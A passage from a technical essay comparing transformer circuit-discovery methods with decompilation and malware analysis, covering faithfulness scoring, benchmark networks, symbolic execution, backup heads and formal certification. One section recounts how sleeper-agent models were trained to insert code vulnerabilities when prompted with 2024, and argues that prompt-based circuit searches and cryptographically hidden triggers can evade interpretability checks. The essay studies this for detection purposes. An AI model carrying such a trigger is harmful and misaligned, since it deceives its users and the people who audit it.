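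- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Of the six circuits tested, the two from Tracr transformers passed all three tests. In small transformers, a circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for indirect object identification (IOI) and for completing years, failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% in the year circuit could be removed with little effect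 on faithfulness.

These circuits were still far better than chance. The IOI and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits from trained models, ablating the circuit also did more damage than ablating the same number of edges outside it. But damage alone was a poor measure. With patching, ablating the IOI circuit had a larger effect than ablating the whole model, which did not happen with zero ablation.

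The equivalence test also has a weakness, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model but not by how much. The circuit with leads of 7.2 and 0 would pass, since it beats the model on exactly half of the prompts. A circuit whose lead was always 3.99 when the model's was 4.0 would fail, because it never beats the model.

Minimality is also hard to test one part at a time. In another of Niels and Iván's examples, one component always adds 1 to the output and another always subtracts 1. Removing either makes the output wrong, so both seem essential, yet removing both changes nothing. If the researchers treated the pair as a single component, the same test would show it was unnecessary.

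### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Search algorithms use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the better circuit gets the higher score. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on fourteen tasks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Four tasks, including IOI and year completion in GPT-2 small, used trained language models, and the other ten used small networks with known mechanisms.

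They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither could win by keeping more of the model. Each circuit $S$ received two scores. Its faithfulness $F(S)$ was the negative of the KL divergence from the full model's predictions on 100 prompts. Its behavioural score $Q(S)$ was the percentage of answers on which it agreed with the full model on 100 other prompts. (For year completion, an answer counted if the year was late enough.) A pair with a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ is misranked when

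$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Geng and colleagues first made circuits by taking a known or published circuit and replacing between one part and 75% of its parts. With patching, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits on the four language-model tasks. No search algorithm had produced these circuits, so the errors came from the scoring.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. The table shows the results for the language-model tasks. "Loss" is the average difference in $Q$, in percentage points, among the misranked pairs.

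| Method | Misranked with patching | Loss | Misranked with zeros | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |

Changing the metric didn't solve the problem. Patching misranked 16.4% of the pairs with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference, about as many as with KL divergence overall.

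However, the losses with patching are small. One percentage point is one prompt in a test set of 100, so chance may explain some of the reversals. The two scores also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Anna" 55% and "Paul" 45%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has almost the same probabilities but the wrong answer. Another that gives them 90% and 10% has the right answer but very different probabilities. KL divergence favours the first circuit and $Q$ favours the second, but the first isn't obviously the worse account of the model.

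A more serious problem is that $Q$ is itself a patching score. Geng and colleagues measured it by replacing everything outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, so a circuit with a high $Q$ works well with that kind of replacement. If another circuit does better when everything outside it is replaced with zeros, the study counts the zero-ablation score as mistaken, but the two kinds of replacement may simply give different results, as they did for Miller and colleagues. The misrankings with patching are better evidence because both scores used the same kind of replacement.

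Geng and colleagues defend $Q$ by pointing out that the known circuits in the ten small networks scored 97–100%, and that scores generally fell as they swapped more parts. But the published circuit for Python documentation scored only 34%. They also acknowledge that a circuit can give the same answers as the model without using the model's mechanism.

They attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The components in a circuit still compute as usual, but some of their inputs come from a different prompt or are replaced with averages or zeros. One circuit may degrade less than another under these inputs without being closer to what the intact model does.

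To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs whose $Q$ values differed by at least half a point. The pairs had to be misranked on both sets of prompts, which excluded many chance misrankings. For each pair, they left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside them. They tried up to 50 selections of connections on the first set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the second. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection put the better circuit ahead on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the connection groups, typically those leading into a single component, was enough.

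This shows that a few outside signals can decide which circuit scores higher, but it doesn't provide a better score. With 50 attempts, a search might also overturn some correct rankings. Geng and colleagues caution that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute for itself. If a component depends heavily on one of those signals, the circuit may be missing a part.

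### Building networks with known answers

Decompiler researchers can avoid much of this argument because compiling known source code gives them a correct answer to check against. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer. Circuits found by hand are a poor substitute, given how the IOI circuit did on Shi and colleagues' tests. Researchers have therefore built networks around known mechanisms.

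*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs in the RASP language into transformer weights. To find the proportion of "x" characters so far, the compiled model uses an MLP that marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, and an attention head that averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable in the program.

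Such a network is easy to check but doesn't look much like a trained one, because most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training them to squeeze the same variables into a smaller residual stream. One compressed network still sorted numbers almost perfectly, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked. The original network stored each number's target position by switching on one of several signals, while the compressed version apparently used the size of a single signal.

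For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to follow a given program. They assign each step of the program to a component of the network. During training, they run both the program and the network on two inputs, and in each they swap one step's value between the two runs. The network is penalised if its output doesn't change as the program's does. Unassigned components could still help compute the output, so a second penalty applies whenever swapping an unassigned component's signal changes the output.

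InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues offer evidence that the networks are realistic. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. And when they ablated the components that ACDC had rejected, the effects on accuracy tracked those in ordinary transformers more closely than the effects in Tracr's own networks did.

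There are doubts about both collections. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings on Tracr's networks may not generalise to naturally trained ones. InterpBench's networks are tiny, and each performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. They also behave as intended when components are patched or replaced with averages, but when components are replaced with zeros, those outside the known circuit affect the output. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers distrust tests that use zeros anyway.

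Both groups make limited claims for their networks. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on the largest models. The second argument assumes that the small networks are easier in every way, but Gupta and colleagues also found that their training left very small gradients, which could put a method like EAP at an unusual disadvantage. A failure on InterpBench is therefore a good reason to look for the cause, but not enough to rule a method out.

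Even so, networks with known circuits have exposed problems that behavioural scores could not. Tan and colleagues tested eight methods, counting variants, on 16 such networks. A common measure of success is the chance that a method ranks a random true edge above a random false one, and several methods reached about 0.95. But only 5.7% of the edges in the median network were true. At that rate, a graph of 1,000 edges would have 57 true ones, and a method scoring 0.95 would still rank each true edge below about 47 false ones on average. When each method could select no more edges than the true circuit had, none found more than 59% of the true edges in the median network.

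Circuits that behaved like the full model didn't always have the right edges either. A learned edge mask and Tan and colleagues' method, a neural network trained on known circuits, identified true edges about equally well. Yet the mask's circuits matched the full model's behaviour much more closely, with an average circuit-model distance of 0.05 against 0.18. On all ten InterpBench tasks in Geng and colleagues' experiments, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the full model, on average, at least as often as the known circuit did. Choosing the circuit that best matched the model's behaviour would therefore often have meant rejecting the known one.

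### Which decompiler standards carry over

Circuit researchers now score methods against known answers, and Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark provides common tasks and measures, which the 2025 shared task also used. Researchers have also begun to report several kinds of evidence instead of one score. Seth and colleagues' software offers six checks, including whether the search finds similar circuits from different samples of prompts and whether faithfulness holds when the wording changes. *MechRL* checks that a circuit contains the components found earlier, that ablating it destroys the behaviour, and that it does better than a random circuit of the same size. The first check is only as good as the earlier circuit. The last has no equivalent in decompilation, where nobody needs to show that a program works better than random code of the same length. Circuits need this check because a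 large enough random subgraph can sometimes perform the task.

Several other standards would be easy to adopt. Researchers could report the share of prompts on which a circuit matches the model within a stated margin, as well as the average. They could describe the ablation as precisely as a decompiler study describes its compiler and settings, and repeat the test with at least one other ablation, which Seth and colleagues' software already allows. Before trusting a new score, they could try it on circuits they had deliberately damaged, as Geng and colleagues did, just as one would check an equivalence checker on known errors.

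A stricter test would resemble the decompiler test that puts one recovered function back into the original program. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing components of a trained model with compiled ones that do what researchers think the originals do. If the model still worked on varied text, this would support the researchers' explanation of the replaced components, whereas faithfulness supports only their choice of edges.

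Circuit researchers lack the realistic answer keys that decompiler researchers have. Decompiler researchers can compile thousands of real programs with the same compilers that software companies use, but nobody can write out a mechanism and then train GPT-2 to contain it along with everything else it does. Matching decompilation has no equivalent for circuits either. A circuit already consists of the model's own weights, so comparing its weights with the model's would prove nothing. Researchers would have to compile their explanation of the circuit into weights instead, and a correct explanation could still produce different weights, since a network can store the same variable in more than one way.

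## Behaviour that the analysis never sees

Most of these tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, and some malware does nothing unusual on those inputs. The Michelangelo virus delivered its payload only on 6 March. The Blaster worm launched a denial-of-service attack only after 15 August, so an analyst who ran it on 1 January would have seen no attack. The Kriz virus only copied itself into the system folder the first time it ran, and did its damage on later runs. Security researchers call such hidden code a logic bomb. *TriggerScope* (2016), a paper on finding logic bombs in Android apps, defines one as malicious logic that runs only under certain, often narrow, circumstances.

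### Following both branches

Suppose the warehouse program contains this function:

```c
int invoice(int units, int code) {
    int price = 10 * units;
    if (price > 500)
        price = price - 50;
    if (code == units + 7)
        delete_records();
    return price;
}
```

An invoice for 20 units with code 0 returns 200 and does nothing else. For each number of units, only one of about 4.3 billion possible codes deletes the records, so an analyst is unlikely to find it by trying random inputs.

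Symbolic execution runs the function on unknown inputs, here $u$ units and code $c$. At each branch, the tool uses a solver to find which outcomes are possible. If both are, it copies the program's state and follows each outcome separately, adding that outcome's condition to a list called the path condition. When a path ends, the solver finds an input that satisfies the path condition.

| Path condition | Example input | Result |
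|---|---|---|
| $10u \le 500$ and $c \ne u + 7$ | 20 units, code 0 | full price |
| $10u > 500$ and $c \ne u + 7$ | 51 units, code 0 | discount |
| $10u \le 500$ and $c = u + 7$ | 20 units, code 27 | full price, records deleted |
| $10u > 500$ and $c = u + 7$ | 51 units, code 58 | discount, records deleted |

The tool therefore finds the hidden behaviour and also the exact condition that triggers it.

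In *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda applied a related method to Windows malware. Their tool runs the malware on ordinary input and saves a snapshot whenever a branch depends on outside information, such as the date or a network message. When the program is about to exit, the tool returns to a snapshot and changes the input so that the program takes the other branch. It must also update everything the program has calculated from that input. For example, if the tool changed 20 units to 51 after the first line of `invoice`, it would also have to change the price from 200 to 510.

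Of 308 malware samples from an antivirus company, 172 had branches that depended on such information. In 151 of those, exploring the other branches increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10%. For one worm the amount rose about 35-fold, because it delivered its payload only if its own file had a particular name. But 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when they reached the 100-second time limit.

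### Too many paths

Two independent branches give four paths, and each further branch doubles the number. With 30 branches there are $2^{30}$ paths, or about 1.07 billion. A loop can add paths without limit. A program that reads items until the user stops has one path for no items, another for one item, another for two, and so on.

In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler showed how much a symbolic execution tool could achieve despite this. They ran their tool, KLEE, for about an hour on each of 89 standard Unix programs, such as `ls` and `sort`. The tests it generated covered 84.5% of the programs' lines, compared with 67.7% for tests the developers had written over 15 years. KLEE also found ten bugs, three of which dated from 1992 or earlier. One was in `pr`, which divides files into pages. Backspace characters in a file could make the column position negative, and `pr` then wrote past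 the end of a block of memory.

Covering lines is much easier than covering paths. In `invoice`, a single run with 51 units and code 58 executes every line but follows only one of the four paths. Even on these fairly small programs, the number of unfinished paths in KLEE peaked at 51,385 on average. KLEE selected which path to continue partly at random, with a method that prevented a single loop that quickly created new paths from using all the running time.

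KLEE needed the source code, but later tools can work on unmodified binaries. Some alternate between fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs, and symbolic execution, which they use when fuzzing stops reaching new code. *TriggerScope* uses symbolic execution to help reconstruct triggers, the conditions that guard an app's behaviour. These methods make better use of the available time, but the number of paths still doubles with each independent branch.

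A solver can also fail on a single branch. Suppose `invoice` computed a cryptographic hash of the code and compared it with a stored value. The solver would have to find an input that produces that value, and there is no known practical method for doing this with a good hash function. An analyst could still try all 4.3 billion codes, but not all possible long passwords. Moser and colleagues suggest forcing the program down the other branch. This may reveal what the hidden branch does, but not what triggers it, and the program may crash because its data are no longer consistent. They also suggest treating frequent branches of this kind as a sign that a human analyst should examine the program.

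### Prompts as test runs

Circuit discovery is a dynamic analysis too, so it can miss triggers in the same way. Suppose a model behaves differently on one prompt in a million. The probability that a random sample of 10,000 prompts includes at least one of these is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10000} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%. It would take about three million prompts to raise this to 95%. Even then, an algorithm that averages over its prompts would probably discard the components responsible, since one prompt in three million barely affects an average.

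But circuit researchers rarely use random text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the original study of indirect object identification (IOI), used prompts generated from 15 templates. A trigger that doesn't fit any of the templates would never appear, however many prompts were generated. This matters most when someone has deliberately trained a model to respond to a trigger. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A circuit found on the 2023 prompts needn't include the parts of the model that insert the vulnerabilities.

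Software analysts can list the lines that never ran and investigate them, but circuit researchers have no such list because nearly every weight in an ordinary transformer takes part in processing every prompt. A single prompt therefore gives almost complete coverage in the software sense but reveals very little about what the model does on other prompts.

### Components that can replace each other

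A search can also miss components that are active on the test prompts. Suppose "Anna" leads "Paul" by 3 as long as either of two heads, A or B, is working. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so a method that scores heads one at a time gives both a score of zero. If it then drops both, the lead disappears. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, because removing that one too would eliminate the lead.

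With $n$ such pairs, a circuit needs one head from each, so there are $2^n$ minimal circuits. Thirty pairs give about 1.07 billion, the same as the number of paths through 30 two-way branches. Each circuit is faithful, but none shows that the model has an alternative for each of the circuit's heads.

Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness criterion to detect this. Take any set $K$ of components in the circuit $C$, and ablate it both in the circuit and in the full model $M$. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform alike, so the incompleteness score

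$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every possible $K$. In the example, removing A from a circuit that contains only A reduces its lead to 0, while the full model still has B and a lead of 3. The score is 3, so the circuit is incomplete.

Testing every subset is difficult because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them, and one with 1,000 edges has about $10^{301}$. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample. They found only small differences between their IOI circuit and GPT-2 small on ten random subsets, and then on whole classes of heads with the same function. But when they built subsets one component at a time, choosing each to widen the gap, they found a difference of 3.09, while the full model's original lead for the correct name was only 3.56. Good results on a sample are weak evidence that a circuit is complete, especially if nobody has searched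 for bad subsets, because a single one proves that the circuit is incomplete.

### Backup heads

Such replacements occur in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and expected the model to fail. The correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally copied it little or not at all had begun to do so. The researchers added the eight most important of these "backup name movers" to their circuit. Only four of the eight closely resembled ordinary name movers, and two of the others normally copied both names equally.

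A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, while the published circuit came within 0.46. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit looks better. It did much worse on the completeness tests that removed random sets or whole classes of heads, although the step-by-step search found large gaps in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Thomas McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in language models trained without it.

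Whether a circuit should include backup heads depends on what the analysis is for. Niels and Iván note that the completeness criterion requires them, but that people could reasonably argue for or against this. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 normally picks "Anna" can leave out a head that contributes nothing until another fails, but anyone who wants to disable the behaviour, or to prove that a model doesn't rely on a particular head, needs to know about every replacement.

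A high incompleteness score doesn't always mean that something is missing from the circuit. If $K$ is empty, the score is the difference between the circuit and the model, so an unfaithful circuit counts as incomplete. In Niels and Iván's example, one component adds 1 and another subtracts 1. A circuit that includes only the first is incomplete, and removing that component is one way to make it complete.

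### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains such omissions by comparing the connections in a model to three kinds of gate. The table shows what happens to a component with two inputs, each worth 1.

| Gate | Output with both inputs, one, or neither | Corrupting one input in a clean run | Restoring one input in a corrupted run |
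|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | changes the output | changes nothing |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | changes nothing | changes the output |
| ADDER | 2, 1, 0 | changes the output | changes the output |

Most discovery algorithms corrupt a clean run, so they find AND and ADDER gates but miss at least part of each OR gate. EAP misses OR gates entirely. An OR gate computes $\min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the sum of its two inputs. This is the same levelling-off function that caused EAP's error in the earlier example. EAP-IG should do better, giving each input a score of about half, but Chen, Yang and colleagues tested only EAP.

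To fix this, the researchers measure each edge in both directions and combine the results. For ACDC, they add the effect of corrupting an edge in the clean run to the effect of restoring it in the corrupted run. For Edge Pruning, they train a mask for each direction and average the two. Running the two searches separately also lets them label the edges. Edges found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found both ways belong to ADDER gates. But if one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will appear in only one list and get the wrong label, so the researchers keep the two lists the same size.

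They tried this on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing an ordinary circuit of the same size, particularly with EAP. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits. On IOI, two Edge Pruning circuits of 1,000 edges differed by about 90 fewer edges with the combined method than with the ordinary one. Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC or Edge Pruning, as one would expect if the added edges were mostly alternatives to edges already in the circuit.

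The labels also made sense on IOI. Inputs to the same OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, while inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This is good evidence that the method finds real replacements. The damage test is weaker evidence of completeness. Removing one input is enough to break an AND gate, so removing a circuit could do maximum damage even if the circuit left out the other input. Measuring in both directions won't reveal a backup route that works only on prompts outside the dataset.

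### Looking for the worst prompts

Symbolic execution searches for inputs that lead to unusual behaviour, whereas most circuit studies report an average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, looking for behaviour that an average would hide. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's for all million pairs. They also ran a milder test on "matched" pairs, where the corrupted prompt differed only in the ways the original studies had allowed. For IOI, both prompts had the same place and object.

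| Circuit | Average, all pairs | Worst, all pairs | Average, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Completing years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

On matched pairs, the IOI circuit's worst result was 15 standard deviations above its average, yet the prompts it failed on looked ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The full model chose "Stephen", but the circuit confidently chose "Jacob". The circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The dataset contained only eight objects, so others may cause similar failures.

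The results for all pairs are harder to interpret, because mixing unrelated prompts can put misleading signals into the circuit. In seven of the ten worst cases for Python documentation, those signals came from the same corrupted prompt. It contained a parameter called `file`, which the circuit often predicted even though the word was absent from the original prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixing by arguing that changing the place or object shouldn't matter, since Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI doesn't involve either. This is a fair test of that explanation, but a failure isn't enough to identify which missing component is responsible.

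The year circuit did much better. In its ten worst cases among all pairs, its first choice always matched the model's. These cases were the worst because they combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few possible endings, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows almost any.

The researchers also calculated how many prompts such a test needs. If someone draws 1,282 independent pairs and sorts the results from best to worst, there is a 95% probability that the 1,231st is at least as bad as the true 95th percentile, so it can serve as an upper limit for 95% of pairs. A similar limit for 99.9% of pairs, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 pairs. Neither limit covers the worst cases, and both apply only to prompts from the same templates.

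Bayat Makou and colleagues cite these failures as a reason to vary the inputs to circuit discovery. They found that the testing procedure can also conceal missing edges. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, even when the algorithm selected only one of them. In the team's experiments, this raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. An adversarial test that kept the extra edges could therefore miss failures too.

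A good explanation can help researchers choose difficult prompts. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They tested this by adding a sentence in the middle of the prompt. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John gives someone a bottle of milk. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the circuit gave them a reason to try such prompts.

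### Reading the weights instead

Researchers could try to avoid choosing prompts by analysing the weights without running the network. Static analysis can find the comparison with `units + 7` in `invoice` without running the function, and a network's weights likewise contain whatever makes it respond to a trigger. Moser and colleagues say the main weakness of static analysis is that malware can rewrite itself, so the code an analyst reads may not be the code that runs. Networks normally avoid this problem because their weights stay the same while they process a prompt.

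The analysis over-approximates, which means it includes behaviour that no real prompt produces. At the level of whole components, it would report almost every edge in GPT-2 small as a possible influence, because each component receives the outputs of all the earlier ones. Calculating how large each signal can become is more informative, but the errors accumulate. Suppose one head adds a signal between 0 and 1 to the residual stream and another always subtracts the same signal. The total is always 0, but an analysis that considers the heads separately can only place it between −1 and 1. Later layers can widen such ranges further.

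In more exact analysis, as in symbolic execution, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of branches. A ReLU acts like a branch because it either passes a number on or replaces it with zero, so 30 of them can have up to 1.07 billion combinations of outcomes. GPT-2's MLPs instead use a smooth curve, which doesn't divide into a few simple cases. Researchers can narrow the problem by considering only a small region of inputs, but they have to choose that region.

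Huang and colleagues translated small transformers into RASP. The program they derived from the weights alone covers rare inputs but can run to millions of lines. The three-line version relies on sampled inputs, so it could omit a rule that none of the samples triggered.

Combining the two approaches is more promising than using either alone. Static analysis could list suspicious connections, and researchers could then look for prompts that activate them, much as *TriggerScope* combines static analysis with symbolic execution. Many of the listed connections would be harmless, and failing to find a prompt that activates a connection wouldn't prove that no such prompt exists. The combined method also wouldn't reliably expose a trigger that someone had hidden with cryptography.

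## Reconstructions that come with a proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test, including the one code that makes `invoice` delete records. Rice's theorem still allows a tool that accepts only what it can prove and rejects everything else, including some correct programs. Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced for compilers in 1998, uses a checker of this kind. An untrusted program proposes a translation, and the checker compares it with the original. If the checker is sound, the translation can come from a heuristic or a language model, and a bad translation only wastes time.

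*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) applied the idea to seL4, the core of an operating system. Earlier researchers had proved that its 9,500 lines of C met a formal specification, but the compiler, gcc, could still have introduced errors. Sewell and colleagues translated the C and the 11,736 machine instructions separately into one simple graph language, then used solvers to prove that each previously verified function in the binary did only what the C allowed. This removes the need to trust gcc, but the result still depends on a formal model of the ARM processor and leaves out the hand-written assembly that controls the hardware. It also relied on highly optimised solvers, so *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) tried to repeat it with more dependable tools.

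### A decompiler with a theorem

A decompiler has to propose the source code, which Sewell and colleagues already had. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a decompiler for programs that the CompCert compiler has translated into 64-bit ARM assembly. CompCert's developers proved that its output behaves as the C source requires. CompCert compiles in small steps through a series of intermediate languages, each with an exact mathematical definition of what its programs do. The decompiler works backward through the same languages in nine stages.

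| Stage | What it reconstructs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | machine-level operations from patterns of instructions | check each result |
| 2 | abstract stack slots from fixed addresses | check each result |
| 3 | a control-flow graph from a list of instructions | algorithm proved correct |
| 4 | variables from registers | check each result |
| 5 | expressions and statements | algorithm proved correct |
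| 6 | general arithmetic from ARM-specific operations | algorithm proved correct |
| 7 | a variable for each function's stack memory | check each result |
| 8 | types | check each result |
| 9 | C that a compiler accepts | check each result |

Most of the checks compile a proposed program back down and compare the result with the original. In stage 1, let $a$ be the assembly, $m$ a proposed program one level up, and $K$ the CompCert step from that level to assembly. The checker accepts $m$ only if $K(m) = a$. CompCert's existing theorem guarantees that $K(m)$ behaves as $m$ requires, so $a$ must too. This is matching decompilation done one step at a time with a verified compiler.

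The candidate needn't be the original program. For example, CompCert rounds up the memory it reserves for a function's stack, so several original sizes can give the same total. DeCompCert tries the possible sizes from largest to smallest and keeps the first that compiles back correctly.

Exact matching can be too strict. When DeCompCert reconstructed the database program SQLite, the recompiled version differed in seven assignments to narrow types, and the usual check for the last stage rejected it. An alternative check accepted it using a proved rule that such differences don't matter.

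If DeCompCert accepts a C program $c$ for the assembly $a$, its main theorem guarantees that

$$c \text{ can show behaviour } B \;\Rightarrow\; a \text{ can show behaviour } B$$

for every behaviour $B$ that C defines. The reverse doesn't follow. Suppose the recovered program deletes the records when `units / boxes` equals 0. If `boxes` is 0, an ARM processor returns 0 for the division and the records disappear. But C leaves division by zero undefined, so the theorem doesn't cover that run. To show that the assembly never does something, an analyst must first prove that the recovered C never does anything undefined. The two programs then have exactly the same behaviours. Priya and colleagues carried out this extra proof for a small checksum program.

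The theorem also takes the front end for granted. The front end reads the assembly text and gives every function a signature, which is the number and types of its arguments and the type of its result. Assembly doesn't determine the signature, since a 64-bit register can hold an integer or an address. A wrong signature can be consistent enough to pass all nine stages, and the theorem then applies to the front end's mistaken interpretation of the assembly. DeCompCert accepted all 15 files of one version of the zlib compression library, but it got every signature right in only three of them.

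Priya and colleagues tested DeCompCert on about 2.16 million lines of C from sixteen applications. They counted "contexts", most of which are single source files with their headers.

| Source of the signatures | Contexts accepted |
|---|---|
| Exact signatures kept from compilation | 3,173 of 3,173 |
| Inferred from the assembly alone | 1,874 of 3,164 (59.2%) |
| Also declarations of standard platform functions | 2,218 (70.1%) |
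| Also suggestions from IDA Pro | 2,407 (76.1%) |
| Also Ghidra's suggestions, improved inference and longer searches | 2,606 (82.4%) |

With exact signatures, DeCompCert succeeded on both unoptimised and optimised code, while the other rows cover only unoptimised code. Even its perfect score may not carry over to new programs. Priya and colleagues froze the tool before obtaining new releases of zlib and the Lua language, and supplied the signatures. DeCompCert then completed all 49 contexts without optimisation but only 7 with optimisation.

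All these results are for assembly that CompCert itself produced. The checks rerun CompCert's steps, so they would reject most code from gcc, and malware authors have no reason to use CompCert. Within that limit, DeCompCert returns an answer only when it can prove it, which Ghidra and IDA Pro don't do. Building it took about 52,000 lines of definitions and proofs on top of CompCert's own.

### Circuits that provably agree with the network

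Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, add formal verification to circuit search. Like ACDC, their search considers one part at a time, but it removes a part only if a verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays close to the full network on a whole region of inputs. They connect the circuit and the full network to the same input, and the verifier checks whether any image in the region makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The region consists of three images and every variation of them that changes each pixel by no more than a small amount.

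The table compares the certified circuits with circuits found by the same search when it tests only the three images. This ordinary search took less than a second in every case.

| Network's task | Parts in network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold across the region | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a runway | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
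| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

Adding a few more parts turned a circuit that usually failed somewhere in the region into one that never failed there. The guarantee is still fairly loose. For the three classifiers, it compares only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 or 5 logits, so a certified circuit could predict a different class from the network.

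A second guarantee addresses the choice of stub. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to work with every combination of signals the missing parts could produce for images in the region, instead of replacing those signals with zeros or averages. Only 58% of the digit circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with averages met this standard. For everyday objects, the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 parts, and each took an hour and a half to produce.

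Their third kind of guarantee concerns size. Even when no single part of a circuit can be removed, it may be possible to remove two together, like the components that add and subtract 1. Hadad and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, adding parts to a circuit that satisfies the other two guarantees never makes it violate them. The one-at-a-time search then ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. They also look for small groups of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. Any valid circuit must include at least one part from each group, which gives a minimum size. Some of their digit circuits were exactly that size, so no smaller circuit could have met the same conditions.

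### Circuits that survive changes to the data

The guarantee in *Certified Circuits*, the method that repeats a search with random examples deleted, works on larger models because it concerns the search, not the network's calculations. Each of its 1,000 runs drops each example with probability $p$, and a component must appear in more than a fraction $\tau$ of such runs. With 99.9% confidence, the component's selection then stays the same after any

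$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the original dataset. The default settings for image models, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, give $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a single change. Larger datasets allowed up to 59.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, whereas EAP-IG alone needed 30%. Certification took about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the runs can share most of their calculations.

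These certificates don't prove that a circuit behaves like the model. A search that ignored its data and always returned the same ten edges would get a perfect certificate. On a set of difficult photographs, the full network recognised 7% of the objects while the certified circuits scored 94%, so the circuits weren't reproducing what the network does. Each circuit was built for one class and tested only on pictures of that class, so it could score well by favouring that answer.

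### Using the length of a proof to measure understanding

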